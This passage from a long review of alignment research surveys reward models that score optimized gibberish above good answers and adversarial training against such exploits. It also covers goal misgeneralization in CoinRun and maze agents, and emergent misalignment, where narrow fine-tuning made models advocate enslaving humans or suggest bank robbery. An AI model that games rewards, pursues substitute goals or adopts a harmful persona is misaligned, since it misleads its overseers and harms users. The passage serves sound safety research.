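| Optimized gibberish, other model's vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimized gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

The two reward models use different scales, so their scores can't be compared. On the Llama model, the best gibberish scored an average of 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers. If the Bradley-Terry formula still held for a gap that large, people would choose the gibberish at odds of more than 200 billion to one.

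One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The higher-scoring response repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. People can see every token in such a response, but they can't state a rule that would produce another one, and no one would have predicted these particular strings. The two tables also led to different gibberish, so the reward model's weakness extends beyond a single phrase.

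### What the random tokens rule out

Text does not score highly just because it is unlike the reward model's training data. Random tokens are about as unlike ordinary answers as text can be, yet on the Llama model they scored about 21 points below GPT-5's answers on average, and none of them beat the answer to its prompt. Before any training, ordinary answers put through the shuffled vocabulary did even worse, averaging −18.15, and only about nine of the 800 beat GPT-5's. The same shuffled vocabulary produced the gibberish that later scored 43.78, so the increase must have come from what the policy learned to write.

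This control rules out a general preference for strange input, but not a preference for a particular kind, such as repetitive text. The winning responses repeat themselves a lot, while uniformly random tokens rarely do. Scoring random fragments with the same pattern of repetition would show how much of the effect comes from repetition alone.

Length also affected the score, though not in the way it does for ordinary answers. Zhang and colleagues cut off the gibberish made with Qwen's token numbers at various points and scored the shortened versions with the Llama model. The shortest had negative average scores. At 1,792 tokens the average was about +7, well below GPT-5's, and adding the last 256 tokens raised it to more than +30. Length alone can't explain the high score, because the random strings were also 2,048 tokens long. The score may depend on the whole sequence or on something in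 its last 256 tokens, and scoring the ending alone would help to distinguish the two. Training scored only complete responses, so it didn't optimize the shorter versions to score well.

The length effect may help explain why the two searches had such different results. Christian and colleagues looked at strings of at most a few dozen tokens, and at that length warm words may score higher than any nonsense. But they also used a different reward model and search method, so length may not be the only cause.

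Ordinary training would be unlikely to reach this gibberish. If the starting policy gives each of the 2,048 tokens a probability of one in 100,000, the gibberish would need a reward advantage of roughly 23,000λ, where λ is the penalty strength, to become as common as a typical answer. Its advantage was about 26 points, so λ would have to be below about 0.001. The threshold may be several times higher, because language models assign a higher probability to a fragment that has already been repeated. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a reward model would score highly than of what a normally trained chatbot will write.

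### Training reward models on their own mistakes

Image classifiers become more robust when they train on attacked images, and the same idea works to some extent for reward models. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, first trained a policy to find answers on which two reward models disagree. If the target model's score r₁ is above its average for ordinary answers to the prompt, the policy receives

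r₁ − c · r₂,

where r₂ is the second model's score and c is about 10. Otherwise it receives a large penalty. The best strategy is to write something that the target scores fairly well and the second model scores terribly. The second model stands in for human judgement.

An attack counted as a success if the reward model scored its answer above an ordinary one that judges considered better. With human judges, 100% of attacks succeeded on a 27-billion-parameter model, 83% on a 70-billion-parameter model and 79% on a 340-billion-parameter model. The 27-billion model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion model to answers without punctuation. Policies that had only been trained too long against the same reward models succeeded about 18% to 24% of the time. In a test with a simulated judge,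 Bukharin and colleagues found that such policies often still wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

To repair a reward model, researchers added about 1,000 new comparisons to its training data, each with an ordinary answer as the winner and an attack as the loser. They retrained the reward model from scratch and then attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual before their quality declined.

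The repair's benefit was mostly stability. In the simulated test, the best policy was only slightly better than the best one trained without the repair, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would have gained little from it. The procedure used about three times as much computing as normal. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another.

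A repaired reward model also resists only the kinds of attack it has been exposed to. This method would miss a mistake that two reward models share, because they would agree. Most of the attacks were fairly readable, and Zhang and colleagues leave training on their own gibberish to future work. Other teams have developed related defences. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies trained against hardened reward models drifted less from their starting point, and a language model acting as judge tended to prefer their answers. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and trains an "auditor" to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal activity, so that developers can withhold the reward.

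### Predictive features or mere errors

The faint patterns in images helped a network classify real photographs. Zhang and colleagues showed that certain gibberish strings score highly, but not that the patterns in them similarly help predict which ordinary answers people prefer. The strings also aren't small alterations of ordinary answers, which the definition of a non-robust feature requires them to be. They therefore have not been shown to exploit non-robust features in the strict sense, and might be closer to the "adversarial bugs" that Crawford and colleagues found in image classifiers.

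To tell whether gibberish exploits a useful pattern or an error in a reward model, we need to ask whether the parts of the computation that respond to gibberish also help the model judge ordinary text. The model's score is itself a feature that predicts human preferences, and gibberish raises it, but that is true of any successful attack on any accurate reward model, so this fact can't distinguish the two.

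Researchers can measure this directly for exploits that have names. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In the training data of several reward models, when only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. This makes the feature 0.31-useful on those pairs, by the definition used for images. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, or 0.09-useful. The researchers then rewrote answers to contain more of one feature while changing as little else as possible. Averaged across the five features, the amount of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. So at least some of these exploits began as predictive features that the reward model came to rely on too heavily.

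The warm tone of the strings that Christian and colleagues found is a less certain case. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) measured how well the tone of ordinary answers predicted which answer people chose. The correlation was about 0.02 for positive sentiment and −0.01 for politeness, so neither predicted much by itself, though they could still help in combination with other features. Positive words are also good answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, so the reward model may have been responding to relevance as much as to warmth.

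Because these features have no names, the evidence about them is indirect, and it weakly suggests that they are errors rather than useful patterns. Adversarial training usually makes an image classifier lose some useful patterns, and therefore some accuracy. The reward models that Bukharin and colleagues repaired showed no measurable loss, and their RewardBench accuracy rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%. But the repair changed only a small part of the training data, and they had used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each model to keep.

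Their attacks also transferred poorly. Those on the 27-billion-parameter model had a weak effect on other reward models, and those on each of the two larger models did not transfer to the other. Poor transfer is a sign of a bug in image classifiers, but it is weaker evidence here because the method searched for answers that a second reward model would score badly, so it was bound to favour mistakes that the two models did not share. Nakkiran's image attacks had the same bias by design. Zhang and colleagues' method uses no second model, so scoring the gibberish from the Llama attack with the Qwen reward model, and vice versa, would be more informative.

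A version of the experiment with mislabelled pictures could settle the matter. Researchers would start with pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. They would add a short string to each answer, optimized to raise the reward model's score for the rejected answer and lower it for the chosen one, until its ranking reversed. They would then label the rejected answer as the winner, train a new reward model on only these pairs, and test it on unaltered comparisons. Everything a person could judge in the training pairs would favor the wrong answer, so if the new model still tended to agree with people, it must have learned something useful from the strings.

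The experiment would need a control that the image version did not, because a reward model starts from a pretrained language model that may already favour good answers. A second copy could be trained on the same reversed labels, with random strings in place of the optimized ones. If the first copy agreed with people clearly more often than the second, the gibberish would contain features that predict human preferences. If both agreed with people equally often, the optimized strings would appear to exploit errors in one particular reward model rather than features that are useful on ordinary text.

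## Game and maze agents trained from scratch

A reward model that scores gibberish above a good answer is faulty, but an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. The clearest cases come from small video games, where a network starts with random weights and learns by trial and error, without any human text. Researchers reward the agent only for what they want, wait until it plays well, and then change the game slightly to see what goal it has learned.

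### A wrong goal from a correct reward

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first full demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays skilful after a small change to the game but uses its skill to pursue the wrong goal. The agent's intended objective, R, is the reward used in training, and its behavioural objective, R′, is the reward it appears to be maximizing. Pursuing R′ also earns a high score on R during training, but not in the changed game.

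An agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on R, the reward that trained it. This distinguishes the failure from a faulty reward, on which a policy can score well while behaving badly. The policy that wrote the "pls halp" summaries, for example, scored very well on its reward model.

Goal misgeneralization differs from incompetence, as an example from Shah and colleagues shows. Their agent moves through a landscape with obstacles and earns points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which it can learn by following a partner that knows the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near one edge because it could no longer navigate. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it still steered around the obstacles, but it followed the partner and kept losing points. It did far worse than an agent moving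 at random, even though its inputs included the points it had just lost.

Langosco and colleagues make the idea of competent pursuit precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path τ. One treats the agent as pursuing some goal, and the other treats it as a device that reacts to each observation by a fixed rule:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), and

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d).

The first sum is over the possible goals R, and the second is over the possible rules d. The weight η is how plausible each goal or rule was before anyone saw the path. A policy has a misgeneralized goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the goals than under the rules.

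They tested this on artificial paths across a 20-by-20 grid. The goal explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for a path that led straight to the goal's former location, but 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it crossed a memorized route. The calculation is impractical for a real game, so researchers watch the agent and judge for themselves.

Shah and colleagues offer a looser definition that applies to any learning system. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view the model as doing that task well. The model is capable of a task if a little further tuning would make it do the task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model is capable of the intended goal in the new setting, but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal. The definition doesn't require the network to represent a goal, so "goal" here describes the model's behaviour rather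 than what the network computes.

### The coin, the cheese and the yellow gem

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and pits, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, with the coin always at the right end beside a wall. They then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, avoiding enemies as well as it had before.

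The same failure occurred in a maze. During training, a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner.

Another maze experiment removed position as a factor by placing the reward, a yellow diagonal line, at random. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to get there. Whether this counts as a mistake depends on whether the developers wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things, since the training could have been the same for either goal.

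An agent can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to the intended goal. In one game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

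These agents behaved consistently across random seeds, unlike the underspecified models that D'Amour and colleagues studied, so the training method seems to have favoured one of the available goals.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn a substitute goal more easily than the intended one because the substitute depends on simpler features or provides more frequent feedback, as keys do compared with chests. "Go right" is a simple rule that helps almost everywhere in a CoinRun level, while the coin is out of view for most of it. Because levels scroll from left to right, most of the actions that training reinforces will also be moves to the right.

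### How much variety prevents the failure

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2% of CoinRun training levels, the agent went after displaced coins much more reliably, and more randomization helped further. In a set of 100,000 levels, 2% is 2,000 levels in which the agent can miss its reward by running past the coin.

Researchers trained agents in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere in a square region in the top right, and varied the region's width from 1 to 16. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner had stopped being a perfect guide to the cheese at much smaller widths.

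Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm, a network with some memory, and ten random seeds. An agent trained with the coin at the far end of the level earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, so it was presumably hitting coins by accident. Spreading the training coins over the last 20% of the level was enough to make the agent collect coins anywhere.

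An agent can also learn the wrong goal even when its training includes evidence against that goal. Shah and colleagues built a grid game in which the agent earns points for apples, loses points when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. After destroying the monsters, it still collected shields at the expense of apples, though no shield had ever earned it a point. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps met situations without monsters during training and behaved almost exactly like one trained on episodes of 200 steps.

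In each of these cases, the researchers knew which feature to vary. A developer who has not considered that an agent might learn the coin's position as its goal has no reason to randomize that position, and any training environment has many features that never change.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to repair the *CoinRun* agent without giving it any reward in the new levels. Their method, concept extrapolation, relies on a proprietary algorithm. An agent trained on ordinary levels explores 50 levels with displaced coins, mostly by moving right, and records what it sees. The algorithm compares these images with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produces two guesses about what the reward was for. One guess corresponded to reaching the right-hand end of the level and the other to getting the coin. A cautious version of the agent then maximizes the average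 of the two guessed rewards. In another version, a person picks the right guess after looking at one typical image for each, and the agent trains on it for another 100,000 steps.

They tested each agent on 50,000 levels with displaced coins:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random choice among moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Average of the two guesses | 65.42% |
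| Guess chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The standard agent does slightly better than random rightward moves, and Armstrong and colleagues attribute this small lead to avoiding monsters and pits. They also describe it jumping up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it, while the repaired agent went back for the coin. Even the best repaired agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. There is no agent rewarded for reaching displaced coins to compare it with, so it is hard to tell how many of those misses came from a wrong goal and how many from the difficulty of the levels.

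The person could easily choose between the two guesses because one image showed a coin and the other showed the end of a level. If the guesses had instead differed in a faint pattern of pixels, the person would have had no basis for choosing.

### What a CoinRun network detects

Before anyone tested agents with the coin moved, *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined a network trained on the original game. Like the agents of Langosco and colleagues, the network had two outputs, an actor that chooses the next move and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate helps the training algorithm judge whether a move went better than expected. The network failed only about one level in 200.

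Hilton and colleagues measured how much each part of a middle layer contributed to the critic's estimate of success, then grouped the parts that tended to contribute together. They could name most of the features, which responded to things such as coins, circular saws, enemies moving left, and the edges of platforms. The names also let them explain some mistakes. For example, the critic's estimate once rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin.

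To check whether a feature's name was accurate, they edited the network so that later layers could no longer use that feature. After they removed the saw feature, the agent died on saws in 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while its other failures hardly changed. This showed that the feature did detect saws. But when they left the network unedited and made the saws invisible, the agent died on them in 32.20% of levels, so the network must have had other ways of detecting saws that the analysis had missed.

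They could find such features only when they trained on many different levels. To measure this, they trained two networks on each of several numbers of levels, and two researchers judged how many of each network's features made sense. The averages were as follows:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features that made sense |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
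| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

Each of these networks completed more than 99% of its training levels. The network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorized how many steps remained in each, using irrelevant objects in the background. A person can see those objects but would be unlikely to predict that the network would use them.

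Hilton and colleagues propose a "diversity hypothesis": interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training data are varied enough at the relevant level of abstraction. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the features they could name corresponded to objects. But the game contains only a handful of visual patterns, and the network's earliest layers mostly seemed to have memorized combinations of colours.

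The researchers call the hypothesis highly unproven. The judgements were subjective, and for one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher thought 52.5% of the features made sense and the other only 8.75%. Both could also sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on. Still, the increase between 1,000 and 30,000 levels is too large for these problems to explain easily.

Training on varied levels evidently did not teach the agent the intended goal. The coin was at the end of every one of the 100,000 levels, so a network could learn a feature with a clear human name, one that detects coins, without learning to seek them. Hilton and colleagues' own network also runs past displaced coins, though the test levels came from a slightly different version of the game.

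### A maze agent with more than one goal

The maze agent provides better evidence about what steers an agent. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right of the maze. Mini and colleagues ran the network in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was outside that region and the path to it diverged from the path to the top-right corner.

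"Go to the top right corner" describes the agent's behavior poorly. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, and in some of the others it reached neither the cheese nor the corner. Whether it took the cheese depended partly on the layout. A statistical model that used three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

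One of those distances was the straight line from the fork in the path to the cheese. It mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps the agent would have to walk. Walls make the straight-line distance irrelevant to the effort of reaching the cheese, so the agent seems to respond to cheese that looks close.

Mini and colleagues then looked for activity in the network that tracked the cheese's position. About halfway through the network, the activity forms 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, and 11 of them had high values where the cheese was. To test whether these grids affected behaviour, the researchers replaced their contents with values from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed 11% of the time when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and 40% of the time when it was in a different place.

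The researchers could also redirect the agent by changing just one of the 32,768 numbers in that layer. Setting a single number in one grid to a large positive value often made the agent go to the matching part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. Editing all 11 grids worked slightly better. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must also track cheese in ways they had not found.

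The researchers recorded the layer's activity with and without cheese in a maze and took the difference. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar difference for the top right corner attracted the agent to that corner, but subtracting it had no effect. If the network stored the strength of each goal as a single number, both edits should have worked in both directions. Subtracting the cheese difference seems closer to hiding the cheese from the agent than to weakening its goal of reaching it.

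The behavioural results mostly held up in more than a dozen networks trained with other cheese regions. The internal results come from a close study of one network and may not carry over to others. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, an analysis of a related agent that collects keys on the way to a gem, calls replication in other environments and network designs the most important next step.

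### Predicting preferences from an agent's training

In the experiments above, researchers found a wrong goal and then explained it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict the goal from the training. Their agents moved through small random mazes and earned a reward for reaching one kind of object, such as a red cross. The goal objects came in three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). The researchers trained an agent on each of the 12 combinations, then trained eight copies of each agent, each with a different red or black object as its second goal. In total they had 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

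Each test maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first. They added a new colour (green) and two new shapes (a filled circle and a hollow diamond), making 24 objects and 276 pairs. Every agent faced each pair 100 times. Training did not determine what an agent should do when neither object was its goal, so its choices might have been haphazard.

The agents' choices were mostly consistent, so an agent trained to reach one object had acquired something close to a ranking of all 24. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score on the scale used for chess ratings and assumed that the agent's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the agent's pairs. In the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often 89.73% of the time. This average covers a larger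 set of 298 agents, including many trained with a distracting second object in the maze, and excludes pairs in which the agent's choices were nearly even.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, as earlier studies of this kind of network had suggested. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred other crosses to other red things. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But an agent trained on red diamonds preferred red things and had little preference for diamonds. The agent that chose a yellow gem over a red line also chose by colour. Which feature matters more seems to depend on the particular shape and colour, and perhaps on the network.

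Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded either. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the feature that was new. For example, an agent that already pursued a different red object before training on red crosses valued crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses alone.

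Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small model. It represents an agent's preferences by ten adjustable numbers, w, instead of the network's 4.8 million. An object's value is

v = φ · Sw,

where φ lists the object's colour and shape and S is a table, the same for all agents, of how strongly the network learns each feature and how far features overlap. The chance of reaching object A before B is e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither. Simulated training raises the value of the goal object until it reaches a fixed level, 1/τ. If the maze contains no other object, this changes w to approximately

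w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ,

where w₀ is its value before that stage. The fraction measures how far the goal object still is from its final value, and Sᵀφ divides the increase among its features.

A simplified example shows how this reproduces the pattern. In it, the learning strengths are 9 for crosses, 6 for rings and 4 for red, close to the fitted figures, and features do not overlap. All values start at zero, and training stops when the values for the goal object's colour and shape add up to 1.

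| Training | Cross | Ring | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.69 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Red ring | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

After training on red crosses, a red ring already has a value of 0.31, so the agent has less left to learn. The ring shape gets a value of 0.42 instead of 0.60, red becomes more valuable, and the old preference for crosses does not change. Reversing the training order makes the agent prefer rings to crosses.

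The full model has 57 parameters, fitted across all 298 agents. From an agent's training history, it correctly predicted the more popular object in 87.71% of clear cases, or 79.03% when the comparison left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage of training was correct in 77.28% and 71.69% of cases, respectively. When Brown and Young fitted the model to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the choices of agents with two stages far better than chance.

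Knowing an agent's earlier goals therefore helps a lot, but knowing their order adds little on average, since a version that ignored order scored 87.10%. The study used one network design, one training algorithm and one random seed per agent, and the objects in the mazes varied in only two obvious ways. The study is the best evidence so far that wrong goals of this kind can be predicted, but a developer would first need to know which features to put in the model.

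### Whether "go right" is what the network computes

Most of these goals are easy to name once somebody has watched the agent play. People can see walls, corners and yellow gems, and anyone could follow the rule "go to the right-hand end". In several cases the researchers could predict the goal, because they had built the misleading pattern into the game to see whether the agent would learn it. The examples are therefore a biased sample, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge about many of their own. The agent that followed its partner is a partial exception, because nobody had designed it to show this failure, but its goal is just as easy to name.

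These agents went wrong without learning an alien concept, because nothing in their training favoured the feature that people had in mind. The agent was rewarded when it touched the coin, which was also when it reached the end of the level, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals. A person would go for the coin because coins are worth having in other games and in life, much as people expect emeralds to stay green rather than grue, but the agent had no such history.

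A name that fits an agent's behaviour may still misdescribe the computation behind it. "Go right" and "go to the wall at the end" describe the same behaviour in ordinary CoinRun levels, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which supports "go right". But the critic gave its highest value estimates just before the wall, where the coin used to be, and in a separate test on 950 images, the presence of a coin made no clear difference to its estimates. The policy and the critic had apparently learned different substitutes for the coin.

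The critic's features are ambiguous too. Hilton and colleagues point out that coins and long walls appear together at the end of every level. If the critic's estimate should rise by 2% there, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both versions give the same estimate on every training level but would respond differently to a coin on its own.

The object names may also be approximate. Hilton and colleagues tried to generate images that would strongly activate the network's features, a method that works well for ordinary image classifiers, but got only featureless clouds of colour. They suspect that the network recognizes objects by small arrangements of pixels, which works reliably within the game but unpredictably on other images. They leave open whether such shortcuts are related to the non-robust features of image classifiers. If they are,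 the feature labelled "coin" would contain patterns that nobody could describe, even though the feature itself is easy to name.

Brown and Young's fitted model gives a similarity for each pair of features, which measures how much training on one raises the value of the other. The similarity between the diamond and the filled circle is 1.28, the highest for any two different features, while the similarity between the diamond and the hollow diamond is almost zero. The ring is more similar to the hollow diamond (0.73) than to the filled circle (0.25). An agent that pursues diamonds may therefore be responding more to something like "solid blob" than to the diamond's outline. Each object was only 16 pixels wide, which may have made the outlines hard to tell apart. A researcher who tested the agent only on the four training shapes would have had no reason to doubt that it was looking for diamonds.

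## Language models that take on a recognizable character

Unlike the game agents, language models are trained on a vast body of mostly human writing before developers fine-tune them, and they often generalize quite differently. After fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example, a model may misbehave in many unrelated tasks, in a way that people would describe as a change of character. This persona-level generalization seems like the opposite of relying on a faint pattern of pixels, because people can easily recognize a villainous character.

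### Insecure code and its side effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and did not mention it. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give malicious advice on other subjects and to advocate enslaving humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour after training on a narrow kind of bad example.

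Training on secure code does not make a model broadly misaligned. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that training on the same insecure answers does not do so either if the users in the examples explicitly request insecure code. The insecure code alone is therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) measured how often emergent misalignment appears in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and, for comparison, on good advice about the same subject. They then sampled 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions and had another language model grade them. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were coherent but misaligned after the harmful training, compared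 with at most one in 240 after training on good advice.

The result is odd if a model learns only the narrowest pattern that fits its data. The rule "put security holes in code, and answer everything else as before" fits all 6,000 programming examples. It also seems a smaller change than a broader rule, since the model already answered everything else well. The examples include no questions about the future of humanity, so they do not rule out a broader rule, but they give no reason to prefer one either. The CoinRun agent learned to go right because going right helped it earn reward in every level, whereas advocating slavery did not help GPT-4o fit any of its training data.

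People can perceive the new behaviour and describe it in one word. But it surprised researchers, so it resembles the features that people can name only after finding them.

### A direction that stands for a villain

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that the effect also occurs outside code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

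To see what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of about 2.1 million directions, learned from GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text. Wang and colleagues measured the average strength of each direction on 44 test questions, before and after harmful fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 that had increased most. They then tested whether each direction affected the model's behaviour by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the layer's activity at every token:

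h′ = h + αd.

Here h is the original activity, d is the direction and α is the strength of the push, which is negative when researchers subtract the direction. They chose α so that at most 10% of the answers became incoherent, and identified the ten directions that controlled misalignment most strongly.

The strongest of the ten directions responds mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Six of the other nine directions related to sarcasm or mockery, such as long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

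These directions suggest an explanation. In pretraining, a model has to predict what many kinds of people would write, including unpleasant ones. When fine-tuning trains the model to give bad advice, strengthening a direction that already represents people who give it is a quick way to lower the loss. In the pretraining text, those people also do other bad things, so the model starts to do them too.

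Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. A set of example answers might convey a villain's whole manner, but a reward is only one number per answer. Such limited information is unlikely to create a villainous character from nothing, so the model probably already had one available.

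The misalignment was also easy to reverse. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model trained on insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code, the share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Using a similar amount of good health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%, but that model still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The original fine-tuning had apparently taught the model both a habit of writing insecure code and a misaligned character, and the health advice removed mainly the character.

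"Toxic persona" does not fully describe what these models learned. Steering with the toxic persona direction made models recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm directions did. Models trained on different subjects also misbehaved in different ways. Those trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. No single direction reproduced any model's full pattern of misbehaviour, so each model seems to have learned a mixture.

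### Tracing the villain to web pages

To find out what kind of text these directions come from, Vetter and colleagues first repeated the search in their four open models. From the directions that had changed most, they chose 126 whose descriptions suggested manipulation, sarcasm, attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, or similar themes. Steering with 25 of these caused misalignment. In the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, the most effective direction made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after harmful fine-tuning. The most effective directions in the other three models reached 35%, 25% and 16%.

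Choosing directions by their descriptions could have biased the search towards features with human names. Most of the directions that changed responded to things like particular tokens or the layout of a conversation, with no obvious connection to good or bad behaviour. As a check, the researchers picked 50 directions at random from the same group in each model. In the three models for which they report averages, the random directions produced misalignment rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones. This check is the closest thing to a test of whether features without an obvious human name cause emergent misalignment. They do not seem to individually, although many of them together might.

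The developers of these models have not published their pretraining text, so Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages from an open collection and ranked them by how strongly each activated a given direction. For the most effective direction in Gemma 3, the top pages were mostly about dark, villainous characters. For other directions, the top pages were accounts of domination and coercion, or pages on varied subjects that shared an ironic or cynical tone. Many of the pages were blogs, political opinion pieces and fan sites.

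Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably make a model misaligned. The researchers took the 1,000 most suitable pages for each of three directions, cleaned them, and paired each with a user request it could plausibly answer. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. They then had GPT-4o mini write new requests and answers, using the pages only as a source of ideas. Fine-tuning on these new examples raised misalignment to about 10% while keeping incoherent answers below 10%. Examples based on Gemma 3's villain pages worked just as well on the smaller Gemma 2, so their effect was not specific to one network.

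The content of the pages still affected misalignment. Gemma 3's misalignment rate was 4.0% when GPT-4o mini based its examples on random web pages, compared with 10.4% for the villain pages at the same training settings.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the role of the assistant rather than teaching the model a new one. This would explain why stories were not enough, since a page about a villain is no evidence that the assistant is one. But unlike the stories, the successful examples were conversations, and a language model had written them. Machine-written text might contain patterns that people do not notice, a serious possibility because language models can pass on traits even through strings of numbers. Fine-tuning on similar conversations written by people would help distinguish the two explanations.

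### Changing what a model reads about AI

Finding pages that activate a direction does not show that such pages created it. A more direct test is to change the pretraining text and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens.

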